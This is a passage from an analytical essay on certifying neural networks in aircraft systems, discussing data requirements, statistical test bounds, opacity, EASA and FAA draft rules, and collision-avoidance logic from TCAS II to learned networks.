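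### Networks with a reference function

Some learned functions have no such gap. Developers may train a network to copy a function that a computer can already calculate, because the network is smaller or faster. The original is the reference function. For the network in one version of ACAS X, it is a computed table.

A reference function is a complete requirement because engineers can use it to calculate the right answer for any input and measure how far the network's answer differs. They can test the inputs where they suspect trouble, run a billion comparisons over a weekend, and sometimes prove a limit on the error across a whole region of inputs. The reference function itself may be wrong, but engineers can check it with the methods they use for any other written function.

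The runway detector has nothing of the kind. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes supervised learning, or training on labeled examples, as a search for an approximation to a function *f* that nobody can easily implement. The developers have pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)), or (*x*, *f*(*x*) + δ), where δ is a small error of measurement or labeling. This notation obscures how much the availability of *f*(*x*) depends on *f*. If *f* is a table in a computer, *f*(*x*) is available for every *x*, but if *f* is "where the runway is in this picture", *f*(*x*) is available only for pictures that a person or an instrument has labeled, and each further check requires another label.

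Simulators fall in between. A flight simulator can supply any number of labeled pictures because it has the exact position from which it drew each one. But it can't take a photograph from a real aircraft and return the position, or reveal errors that depend on something missing from its graphics.

The distinction explains much of the disagreement between Ford and the pessimists. Collins began with a network that replaced an existing calculation of cruise altitude, and checking the behaviour of such a network can be very thorough on its own. The same check on a runway detector covers only the labelled images.

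### A requirement about data

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to write requirements for a runway network. The FAA sponsored the work, by a team mostly at GE Aerospace, but has not adopted it as policy. The paper analyses a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate network, which estimates the aircraft's lateral distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. The flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and commands the autopilot. The team assumes development assurance level A because losing the steering, or steering wrongly, could be catastrophic.

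Their main requirement is that the network compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's during approach and landing, when it receives a filtered image. The requirement gives no tolerance and omits lateral distance, the network's other output. These requirements are illustrative, and an engineer could fix both omissions in a few minutes. The low-level requirement is a harder problem. In conventional software it would describe the calculation, but here it describes the training data, which must include altered copies of images that exercise "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions.

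This is the clearest support for the premise that data stand in for the missing requirement, because the data have taken its place in the documents. Paul and colleagues class the data requirement as derived, the DO-178C term for a requirement that does not trace directly to a higher-level one. Their safety assessment identified a failure condition in which the network misreads a slightly distorted image, and they wrote the requirement to mitigate it. An inspector can trace the requirement to that failure condition and confirm that the training set contains tilted and noisy images, but cannot confirm that the "known" variations are all the ones that matter.

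Even a perfect data set would specify less than a requirement, because it gives the right answer only for the examples it contains, while a requirement rules out wrong behaviour wherever it applies. Two training runs on the same images can produce networks that agree on all of those images but disagree on a new one.

The network in the study reduces each picture to a grid of 8 by 16 grey squares. Even at that size, the possible inputs vastly outnumber the 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, so there will always be inputs on which the network has been neither trained nor tested. Most possible inputs are visual noise that no camera would produce, but nobody has a formula that separates these from the images a camera would produce.

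Finite testing is not unique to machine learning. Engineers flight-test the pitch-hold law on only a few of its possible inputs and rely on its equation for the rest. A finite sample becomes a serious problem only when no rule connects the tested inputs to the untested ones.

The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. Engineers still have the top-level requirement to test against, but they lose the requirements beneath it and the links from those requirements to the weights. This loss matters less at level D, where DO-178C does not demand low-level requirements, and more at each level above. The purpose of testing also changes, from showing with each test that one requirement is met to estimating how often the network is wrong.

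### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA addresses this with learning assurance, which adds activities for data and training to those for ordinary software. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the aim as justifying confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model should then meet its requirements, generalise to inputs outside its training data, and stay accurate under disturbance.

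EASA worked out the steps with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based flight software, in a project that ran from July 2019 to March 2020. A second project, which ended in May 2021, examined the steps that the first had left out. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from system requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger assemblies. The joint projects used a W, because a learned component goes down and up twice, once to produce a trained model and again to put that model on an aircraft computer. For the runway network, the steps that Cima and colleagues list would go roughly like this:

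1. **Requirements.** Engineers give the network its accuracy requirement and define its operational design domain, for example named runways, day and night, and rain up to a stated intensity.
2. **Data requirements and collection.** They turn that domain into requirements on the images and the accuracy of the labels. They then collect the images, label them and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
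3. **Planning the training.** Before training starts, they choose the measures of performance, the candidate designs and the strategy for selecting among them.
4. **Training.** The algorithm sets the weights from the training set. Developers compare candidates on the validation set and repeat the cycle until they settle on one.
5. **Verification of the trained model.** They run the chosen network on the test set, which has played no part so far. The results give an estimate of performance on new images, and the failures go to the safety analysts.
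6. **Implementation.** They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the machines used for training.
7. **Verification of the deployed model.** They check running time and memory, as for any software, and check that the accuracy has survived the conversion.
8. **Independent check of data and learning.** Reviewers return to the data to confirm that they matched the requirements and that the developers used them correctly throughout.
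9. **Verification of the system.** Ordinary system tests close the outer V.

Converting a trained network for deployment changes it, so the deployed version needs its own verification. For instance, engineers may store each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Each rounding is tiny, but thousands of them can add up and shift an answer that was already near a limit. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that checking hardware and software components separately will not reveal whether the installed model still matches the trained one, so engineers have to compare the two after integration.

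The hardest step is meeting the data requirement. Agogino and colleagues ask for data that are at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate. Suppose engineers list ten factors that affect a runway image, such as sun angle, rain and paint wear, and divide each into five bands. Covering every combination would take 9,765,625 kinds of image. Covering the 1,125 pairs of bands from different factors is practical, but could miss a failure that needs low sun, wet asphalt and worn paint together. Neither approach accounts for a relevant factor that nobody listed. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, an air-taxi developer, told the panel described by Evans that proving data fully represent the operating conditions is "hard, but it's manageable with rigor and documentation". Documentation is manageable, but proving completeness is harder, and Paul and colleagues still list efficient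 tests of representativeness among their open questions.

This process does allow a new kind of traceability. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe records that link the raw data, through each training run, to the exact model on the aircraft. An investigator who finds a fault can use these records to identify the images and settings behind it. The records show where the weights came from, but tests are needed to determine whether the weights are right.

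According to Daedalean, the FAA published a report in 2022 on a joint project that flight-tested the company's landing system and examined whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the FAA's intent.

### How much a test set can prove

The test in step 5 rests on a simple piece of mathematics. Suppose engineers count the network as wrong on an image if its answer is outside the tolerance. Let *p* be the unknown share of wrong answers it would give in service and *q* the share it gives on *n* test images. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the chance that the two differ by *e* or more:

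P(|*q* − *p*| ≥ *e*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*ne*²)

Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable risk *d* and solving for *n* gives the number of test images that is enough:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*d*) / (2*e*²)

| Margin *e* | Risk *d* that the estimate misses by more | Test images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 5 percent | 738 |
| 1 percentage point | 5 percent | 18,445 |
| 1 percentage point | 1 in a million | 72,544 |
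| 0.1 percentage points | 5 percent | 1,844,440 |

Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra images, but ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many. The size of the network does not appear in the formula, so the bound holds equally for a decision tree with eight outcomes and a network with a billion weights. Opacity does not affect this remedy for learnedness, because an authority can use the bound without understanding the model.

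For rare failures, another rule needs fewer trials. If a network makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Showing that it makes fewer than one error in 100,000 images would take about 300,000 images without an error. But aviation sets its limits per flight hour, and a camera that takes one picture a second takes 3,600 in an hour. If a single bad answer could cause a major failure condition, the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour would become about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per image, and the test would need around a billion images without an error. Designers avoid this by having the system combine successive images, or several sensors, before it acts. They then have to know how often errors occur together, because a camera dazzled by the sun in one frame will probably be dazzled in the next.

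The bound also depends on how the engineers use the test set. If they try many networks on it and keep the best, its score will be partly luck. Testing 1,000 candidates fixed in advance raises the requirement in the second row from 18,445 images to about 53,000. If the engineers look at the test failures, adjust the training and test again on the same images, the simple formula no longer applies. Cima and colleagues warn that developers must carefully control such repeated use. Paul and colleagues want the development team and the team that qualifies the finished product to use separate data.

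Test images can just as easily fail to be independent. The images in the GE study come from a simulated aircraft moving along a runway, at one frame per second, so neighbouring frames share the same light and almost the same view. If all 26,396 test images were independent, they would fix the error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. But if they came from 100 runs (an invented number), the system might be either right on every frame in a run or wrong on every frame. In that case, the effective sample size would be 100 and the margin about 14 points.

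### When service differs from the test

Hoeffding's bound assumes that the test images and the images in service come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of image is as likely in service as in the test. Paul and colleagues report results that show what happens when this assumption fails. Researchers had trained four networks, one each on morning, afternoon, night and overcast images, and a fifth on all four kinds. The figures are squared errors that combine distance and angle, so their ratios are more informative than their absolute values.

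| Training images | Error in the same conditions | Error at night |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| All four | 2.7 to 3.7 by day, 15.7 at night | 15.7 |

The morning network does about 45 times worse at night than in the morning. A test on morning images would have been statistically sound, and the network would have done well on it. More morning images would have made the estimate more precise without revealing the poor performance at night.

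Here it was obvious to the engineers that they should test the network at night. They can also allow for a change in how often each condition occurs, because the study measured the error in each condition separately. The network trained on all four conditions has an average error of about 6.4 over the whole test set, but an operator that lands at night half the time should expect about 9.5. The engineers can't do this calculation for a condition that nobody tested. All the images show one simulated runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, so the study didn't measure the error at another airport or with a real camera.

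Paul and colleagues add two protections. The first is a filter in front of each network that should reject images unlike the training data, although they leave open how to define "unlike" for inputs as complicated as pictures. The second is that the flight management system must announce a failure when all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles, because a network has no information beyond what it learned and so cannot detect its own mistake on a normal but new image. But if the developers trained all three on similar data, an unfamiliar scene could lead them to the same wrong answer, and the system would miss it, just as it would miss a programming error present in every copy. Paul and colleagues present the triple arrangement only as a simple illustration, and other designs could compare the cameras with a different type of sensor.

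### Why bounds from complexity are loose

EASA's guidance asks applicants for quantifiable limits on how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data used to build it. One approach uses the training images themselves, which would save collecting a large separate test set. The difficulty is that the training algorithm chose the network because it did well on those images. To allow for that, the bound has to hold for every network the algorithm could have chosen. If there are *N* of them, then with probability at least 1 − *d* the gap between training error and true error is, for all of them at once, at most

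√( ln(2*N*/*d*) / (2*n*) )

A network with *k* weights of 32 bits each can take 2 to the power 32*k* different forms, so ln *N* is about 22*k*. If its first layer is the 128 grey squares, the tiny network in the GE study has about 2,300 weights, counting the constants. With 179,327 independent training images and a risk of 5 percent, its true error rate could exceed its training error rate by up to 38 percentage points. For an image network with 10 million weights, the formula gives about 2,500 percentage points, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Reducing the gap to one percentage point for that network would take about a trillion images.

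The bound is loose because it covers the worst network of that size, including one that has only memorised its examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that such networks exist by training standard image networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned the training labels almost perfectly, although the labels contained no pattern to generalise. Any bound that depends only on the size of the network and the number of images must therefore give the same gap for a network that generalises and one that has memorised random labels.

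Mathematicians have found tighter bounds, for instance for networks that can be greatly compressed, and some of these bounds give meaningful figures on small image collections. The usual bounds all still assume that data in service come from the same distribution as the training data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that an EASA research project, MLEAP, has looked for practical ways to meet the agency's objective. For a large network that detects runways, a separate test set is still simpler and stronger evidence.

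### Draft rules and an unpublished standard

As of early December 2026, neither the European rules nor the industry standard for learned systems is final. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA says it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. Bailey wrote in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) that EASA had also promised a second proposal during 2026, which would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. The second proposal had not appeared as of September.

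Meanwhile, in June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its non-binding concept paper on AI, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and to operations where the human user may be absent.

The industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has been delayed repeatedly. In mid-2025 EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, gave a target of the end of that year. By August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, after a first ballot at SAE brought in about 1,800 comments. The page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027. The first issue will cover only frozen models and go no higher than level C.

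The FAA has a more basic objection than delay. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three likely applicants (Leonardo, Airbus and Collins), report its concern that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished product. In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system:

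- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data;
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain;
- expected error when the model makes predictions;
- the level of statistical confidence in its output;
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes;
- data completeness, or whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The agency's objection is consistent with its acceptance of DO-178C, which also judges software largely by how its makers developed it. Conventional development produces requirements and readable code that a reviewer can use to check the product, while a learning process produces data sets and training records. A company could carefully follow every step of the W and still produce a network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway, and only examining the network would reveal the error.

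The committee replied to the FAA in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE pointed out that the draft starts from system-level requirements and a system-level hazard assessment, and called its approach performance-based. They treated machine learning safety as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, since the W-shaped process already includes tests of both the trained and the deployed model. They disagree about how much the case for certification should rely on those tests.

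Giving the tests more weight makes most sense where a reference function exists, because engineers can then measure the product's error on any input. For the runway network, precision and expected error have to be estimated from a sample, subject to the conditions of Hoeffding's bound. Sensitivity is easier to test because engineers can alter an image slightly and compare the two outputs without knowing the right answer, though a network with stable outputs can still be wrong. Data completeness is the hardest requirement to meet. An applicant could cover time of day by adding night images, but would also have to know every other condition that changes how a runway looks.

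## Opacity: internals that do not show what the system will do

When engineers can read a design, they can see which conditions affect it without having to guess them. The pitch-hold law uses only pitch, commanded pitch and pitch rate, so the colour of the runway cannot affect it and nobody has to test for that. A network that takes in a whole camera image might respond to worn paint, the shape of a cloud or something nobody has thought of, and an engineer can't tell which from its weights.

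### What a readable design is for

Certifiers examine a system's design to find behaviour that nobody asked for, judge whether the tests were adequate, and extend the test results to untested inputs.

Suppose all the training images came from an airport with a row of parked aircraft beside the runway, and the network learned to use that row to find the runway's edge. Hand-written software would need code that detects parked aircraft to behave this way, and a reviewer would find no requirement for that code. In the network, the same weights may respond to both the runway's markings and the parked aircraft, so the reviewer has no separate part to check against the requirements. Vidot and colleagues conclude that the usual development activities cannot measure or prevent unexpected behaviour that training introduces.

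*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance network at Boeing. The network always turned the aircraft away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but at the minimum distance it did not turn away from an oncoming one. Cofer's team found this by mathematically searching the network's behaviour, not by reading its weights.

### Why full coverage proves little

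Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that the strictest structural coverage, required for level A, checks the tests, exposes unintended code, and forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code. The last happens because testers write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code.

None of this works for a neural network. The program that runs one is built around a short loop that computes each unit's weighted total and, in a common design, replaces any negative total with zero. A single image sends every unit through this loop. Some totals will normally be negative and others positive, so the image also exercises both outcomes of the test for a negative number. One image can therefore satisfy even the level A criterion for this part of the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input also exercises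 all the units of the network itself to some degree, so one test case can give 100 percent coverage. A network with random weights would get the same coverage score as a well-trained one.

Engineers could use a stricter measure and count how many patterns of on and off units the tests have produced. In this design, a unit is on when its total is positive and off when its total is replaced with zero. A network with only 32 such units has up to 2³², or about four billion, patterns, and the 26,396 test images in the GE Aerospace study could produce at most 0.0006 percent of them. Some patterns may be impossible, and many of the others may never occur in flight, but nobody has a list of the ones that matter.

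The patterns also show why test results are hard to extend. For a fixed pattern, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, much like the pitch-hold law. Two well-chosen tests are enough to measure K1 and K2, and the law then gives the elevator command for every other input. An engineer could do something similar for one pattern of the network, but the next pattern has different weights. The network can have up to four billion patterns, each in effect a simple control law that joins its neighbors at the edges.

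Ordinary software has a version of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the output of a digital system can jump suddenly after a small change of input, so engineers can't assume that a program works between two points where it passed a test. The output of the network described here never jumps, but it can change very steeply. If each of ten layers doubles a difference, a small change in the image grows about a thousandfold. The places where an ordinary program's behaviour changes are written as conditions in the code, so a programmer can at least find them and test on both sides of each one.

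### Three billion hours

Without insight into the design, engineers have to rely on how the system performs. Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of *p* per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*pt*). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *p*, the engineers must run the test for so long that a system with rate *p* would have had only a 5 percent chance of passing:

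e^(−*pt*) = 0.05, so *t* = ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*

The table applies this to the permitted rates for each class of failure condition. The last column assumes each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure condition | Permitted rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running continuously | Fleet of 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 4 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
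| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 10,000 years |

A single failure would make the test longer still. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA did a similar calculation for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter per hour. They found that engineers should expect to wait about 1.1 million years for a first failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

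They then examined several ways of shortening the test. One is to fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after programmers had removed one bug to less than 0.1 percent after six. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

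The delay arises because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A reviewer can notice such a fault in readable code, no matter how rarely it causes a failure.

Engineers can also test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month could meet the same target in 16 days if engineers can test it ten times a second. This doesn't help with conventional flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second and usually need most of their computer's speed to keep up. It could help with a small network that has a reference function. At one input per second, three billion hours is about 10¹³ inputs, which a computer that makes a million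 comparisons a second could check in four months. The engineers would still have to draw the inputs in the right proportions, including very rare ones. For a runway detector, someone would also have to supply 10¹³ correct answers.

How much redundancy helps depends on whether the programs' errors are independent. Suppose three programs vote and each gives a wrong answer once in a million inputs. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together about three times in 10¹² inputs, which at one input per second is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the rate could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Testers can't rule out shared errors at the rates that matter. If two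 versions failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century would probably not reveal it.

Littlewood and Strigini say that programs share errors partly because some inputs are harder than others. Even programs written by teams with no contact tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

### What prior evidence can add

Engineers judge an aircraft computer by its test hours, but also by who built it, by what method, and how similar products have performed. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with new observations, to ask how much this background knowledge can add to the test results.

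They begin with an observer who knows nothing about the system except that it has run for *t₀* hours without failing. In their model, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

A thousand hours without failure give an even chance of a thousand more, so an observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first watch the system run that long without failing.

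An observer with a strong prior belief can become confident in the system sooner, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior belief, not the testing. Suppose an engineer already thinks there is an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failing. In the simplest version of the model, after a thousand failure-free hours of testing, the engineer should think there is an even chance that it will run for 1,001,000 hours.

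The engineer therefore needs a good reason for the belief, and a successful track record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance of it working again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, so the next product has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Combining a good record with a long test helps, but not enough to reach the strictest targets.

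Knowing how a system is designed can justify more confidence in it. Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs, small changes to trusted ones, and separate systems for safety functions, partly because these make a product easier to analyse. They also thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but a proof covers only a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply this reasoning to machine learning. They argue that testing alone is not enough for critical systems and that engineers also need to understand the internals, which is infeasible for opaque learned components.

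Opacity therefore matters most when the required failure rate is too low to verify by testing. An authority could test a network for 3,000 representative hours, without examining its internals, if the function it performs would cause only minor harm by failing. When failure would be catastrophic, testing can provide only a tiny part of the evidence needed, and the network's internals do not provide the rest.

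### Where regulators have drawn the line

The first European limits on machine learning in aircraft fall close to the point where testing becomes impractical. EASA said it would initially accept only applications with no learned component at level A or B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It also restricted applicants to supervised learning completed before the system enters service. An applicant can't avoid the limit on levels by placing the network inside a larger system and claiming a lower level for the network. The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 has the same cut-off, and its committee had not agreed on guidance for A or B.

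The draft still had that limit in early December 2026. By then EASA had begun to relax the other restriction with its draft guidance on reinforcement learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect EASA to revisit the limit on levels too as assurance methods improve. The FAA favours starting with low-criticality functions, such as level D advice to pilots.

Opacity plausibly explains the cut-off between levels B and C. A fleet of 100 aircraft could accumulate the failure-free hours needed for a major failure condition in a year, but would need a century for a hazardous one. The lack of detailed requirements, which is due to learnedness, explains it less well. DO-178C requires them from level C upwards, so if their absence were the only obstacle, the cut-off should come between C and D.

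Bezzecchi and colleagues give broader reasons for EASA's policy, namely that operators have little experience with machine learning and the industry has no accepted assurance techniques for it. A cautious regulator might have set the same limit for any new technology. The limit also covers networks whose opacity may be manageable. Cofer, of Collins Aerospace, proposed allowing neural networks up to level A if they have a few well-defined numerical inputs, such as speed and distance. The weights of these networks may be as hard to interpret as those of any other network, but engineers can cover the whole range of inputs with mathematical analysis or extremely dense testing. Cofer accepted that complex networks, including those that process images, could not yet meet the same objectives. For level D, he proposed treating the software as a black box, with some added information about its data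 and basic structure.

This suggests that opacity better explains why image networks are excluded from levels A and B than why all networks are. Unreadable weights are a serious obstacle when the range of inputs is also too large to cover.

### Medicines with no known mechanism

Doctors often use treatments that nobody fully understands. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium affects mood remains uncertain. He argued that medical AI, like these drugs, should have to be backed by careful evidence that it works, and that insisting on explanations could sacrifice accuracy.

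Sensible explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, cardiologists gave certain drugs to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were linked to a higher risk of death. A large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. If London is right about medicine, an aviation authority might also do better to demand good trials and worry less about what is inside the network.

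The comparison is weakest on the failure rates each field tolerates. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the rule from the table shows that fewer than about one in 1,000 patients will. That may be good enough for a serious illness. In 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a trial found about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, against 0.8 in patients taking a placebo. The difference, about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of treatment, was large enough to end the drug's sale. It is about 800 times the rate that aviation rules permit for each catastrophic failure condition. A trial of a few thousand people can detect a difference of that size, but a trial able to detect a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would be too large to be practical.

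Drug trials also produce better evidence than most tests of a network. Researchers assign patients to the drug or the placebo at random, so they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the drug. Patients' outcomes are usually independent of one another, whereas thousands of consecutive camera frames may share the same glare.

Finally, the conditions of use change less for a drug than for a neural network. A drug remains the same molecule, and the human body works much as it did during the trial. A runway network may meet a new airport or a different camera, and retraining it changes its weights, which is like making a new drug. The difference is one of degree, since drug trials often leave out pregnant women and very old patients, and bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

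London's argument concerns medical decisions, where a doctor can often compare the system's advice with other evidence. The argument also applies well to aircraft functions at level D, and it may apply at level C if the operator can collect enough representative experience. At levels A and B, the trials it relies on would take too long.

### Does reading the code make software safe?

The limit on testing also applies to readable software. No manufacturer tests a conventional flight computer for three billion hours before certification. Littlewood and Strigini quote earlier versions of the standard, which omitted numerical targets for software errors because no available method gave sufficiently trustworthy results. A sceptic can therefore ask whether aviation has better evidence for conventional software than it would have for a neural network.

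John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, has raised this question for years. Authorities permit a hundred times fewer failures at level A than at level B, but DO-178C has only two more objectives at level A (71) than at level B (69). Level A also requires more independent checking, but nobody has shown that the additional work reduces failures a hundredfold. In his slides *Scientific Certification*, Rushby sums up the attitude behind such standards as "we'll show how hard we've tried" and finds little evidence that more of this work is better.

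When Rushby wrote *New Challenges* in 2011, investigators had not attributed any aircraft crash in passenger service to a software error. But he notes that this may also be because the industry investigates accidents thoroughly, changes its designs slowly, and relies on a few experienced companies. He also observes that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say the same of accidents to modern aircraft, with MCAS as an especially bad case. This could mean that checking code against requirements works extremely well, or that coding errors were never the main danger.

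Rushby's own explanation, which builds on work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, is that assurance supports a claim of "possible perfection". Perfect software would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but careful work can make it more likely. The probability of failure is then at most

(chance that the software is imperfect) × (chance that it fails, if imperfect)

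Nuclear regulators typically assume that the software is imperfect and test it to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely on assurance to make imperfection unlikely. Rushby doubts that this achieves a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Judging from several serious incidents, he thinks the rate for recent software may be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If extensive testing of whole aircraft has already reduced the chance that imperfect software fails to 10⁻³, then DO-178B, the version of the standard then in force, may have reduced the chance of imperfection to only about 10⁻⁴.

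Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show how this idea gets around the limit on testing. Let *F* be the chance that the software has no dangerous faults, and *q* the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The chance of *n* flights without a failure is

*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the flights add up, but the first does not. If *F* is 0.99, there is at least a 99 percent chance that the software will never fail, whether the fleet makes a thousand flights or a billion. Flight tests only have to cover the remaining 1 percent chance for the first few months, while the fleet is small. The flights in those months provide the evidence for the next few, when there are more aircraft.

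Rushby and colleagues call this the first scientific explanation of how certification works in practice, but the explanation needs a believable value for *F*. They propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of flawed detailed requirements, though the answers would still be expert opinion. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) warns that expensive analyses used to claim that accidents will be rare enough are often wrong.

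Nobody has measured how much reading the code contributes to the good record. That is a poor reason to stop reading it, because the record comes from the whole practice, and a manufacturer that leaves out one part can't assume the record will continue. But without that measurement, authorities should not treat a readable design as proof of a failure rate.

A reviewer who understands the pitch-hold program can reasonably think that it is perfect, in the sense that it contains no dangerous faults. Developers of an image network that detects runways can't claim that it is perfect, because they have already measured how often it is wrong. They can claim only that the rest of the aircraft will always keep its errors from becoming dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, therefore want assurance to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe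 AI".

Experience in service could still build confidence in such an aircraft, a few months at a time. But each retraining may change the network's behaviour on any input. Engineers can often show which functions a correction to conventional code could affect, and keep the evidence for the rest. They can't yet do this by inspecting a retrained network, so the hours flown with the old version are much weaker evidence for the new one.

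## Collision avoidance in three versions: written rules, a computed table and a neural network

In aircraft collision avoidance, an onboard computer detects a nearby aircraft and advises the pilot how to avoid it. Engineers have built the decision logic as handwritten rules, as a computed table and, in research prototypes, as neural networks trained to copy such a table. They can find out what retraining has changed in one of these networks by comparing its outputs with the answers in the table.

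The three versions do roughly the same job, so they come close to a natural experiment on how the origin and readability of the logic affect certification. The match is imperfect because the written rules and the table for airliners advise pilots to climb or descend, while most of the network research started from a table for uncrewed aircraft that advises turning left or right.

### TCAS II: rules that people wrote

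Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II. When another aircraft, called the intruder, becomes a threat, the system issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not climb". In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) describe how TCAS II detects a threat. It divides the distance to the intruder by the closing speed to get a time called the range tau. A similar calculation for height gives the vertical tau. It issues an advisory if the two aircraft might come too close horizontally within a threshold time without enough vertical separation.

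At cruising height the threshold is 35 seconds. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each reach it when they are about 9.3 nautical miles apart. The rule works badly when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 10 knots have a range tau of three minutes, but a slight turn by the intruder could bring them together much sooner. The designers therefore added a "modified tau", which is always shorter because it allows for the intruder accelerating towards the other aircraft.

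Each such rule is easy to understand, but TCAS II accumulated them over several decades. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that it contains many hand-tuned parameters and "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". When engineers tried to correct one part of the logic, they caused unexpected effects in others. So the written version was already somewhat opaque, much like the climate models that Creel describes.

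### How a computer works out the best advisory

Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed that engineers should stop writing rules and instead describe the problem to a computer as a Markov decision process. This has four parts:

- states, which describe the situation, such as the aircraft's relative height and speed;
- actions, here the possible advisories, including none;
- probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action;
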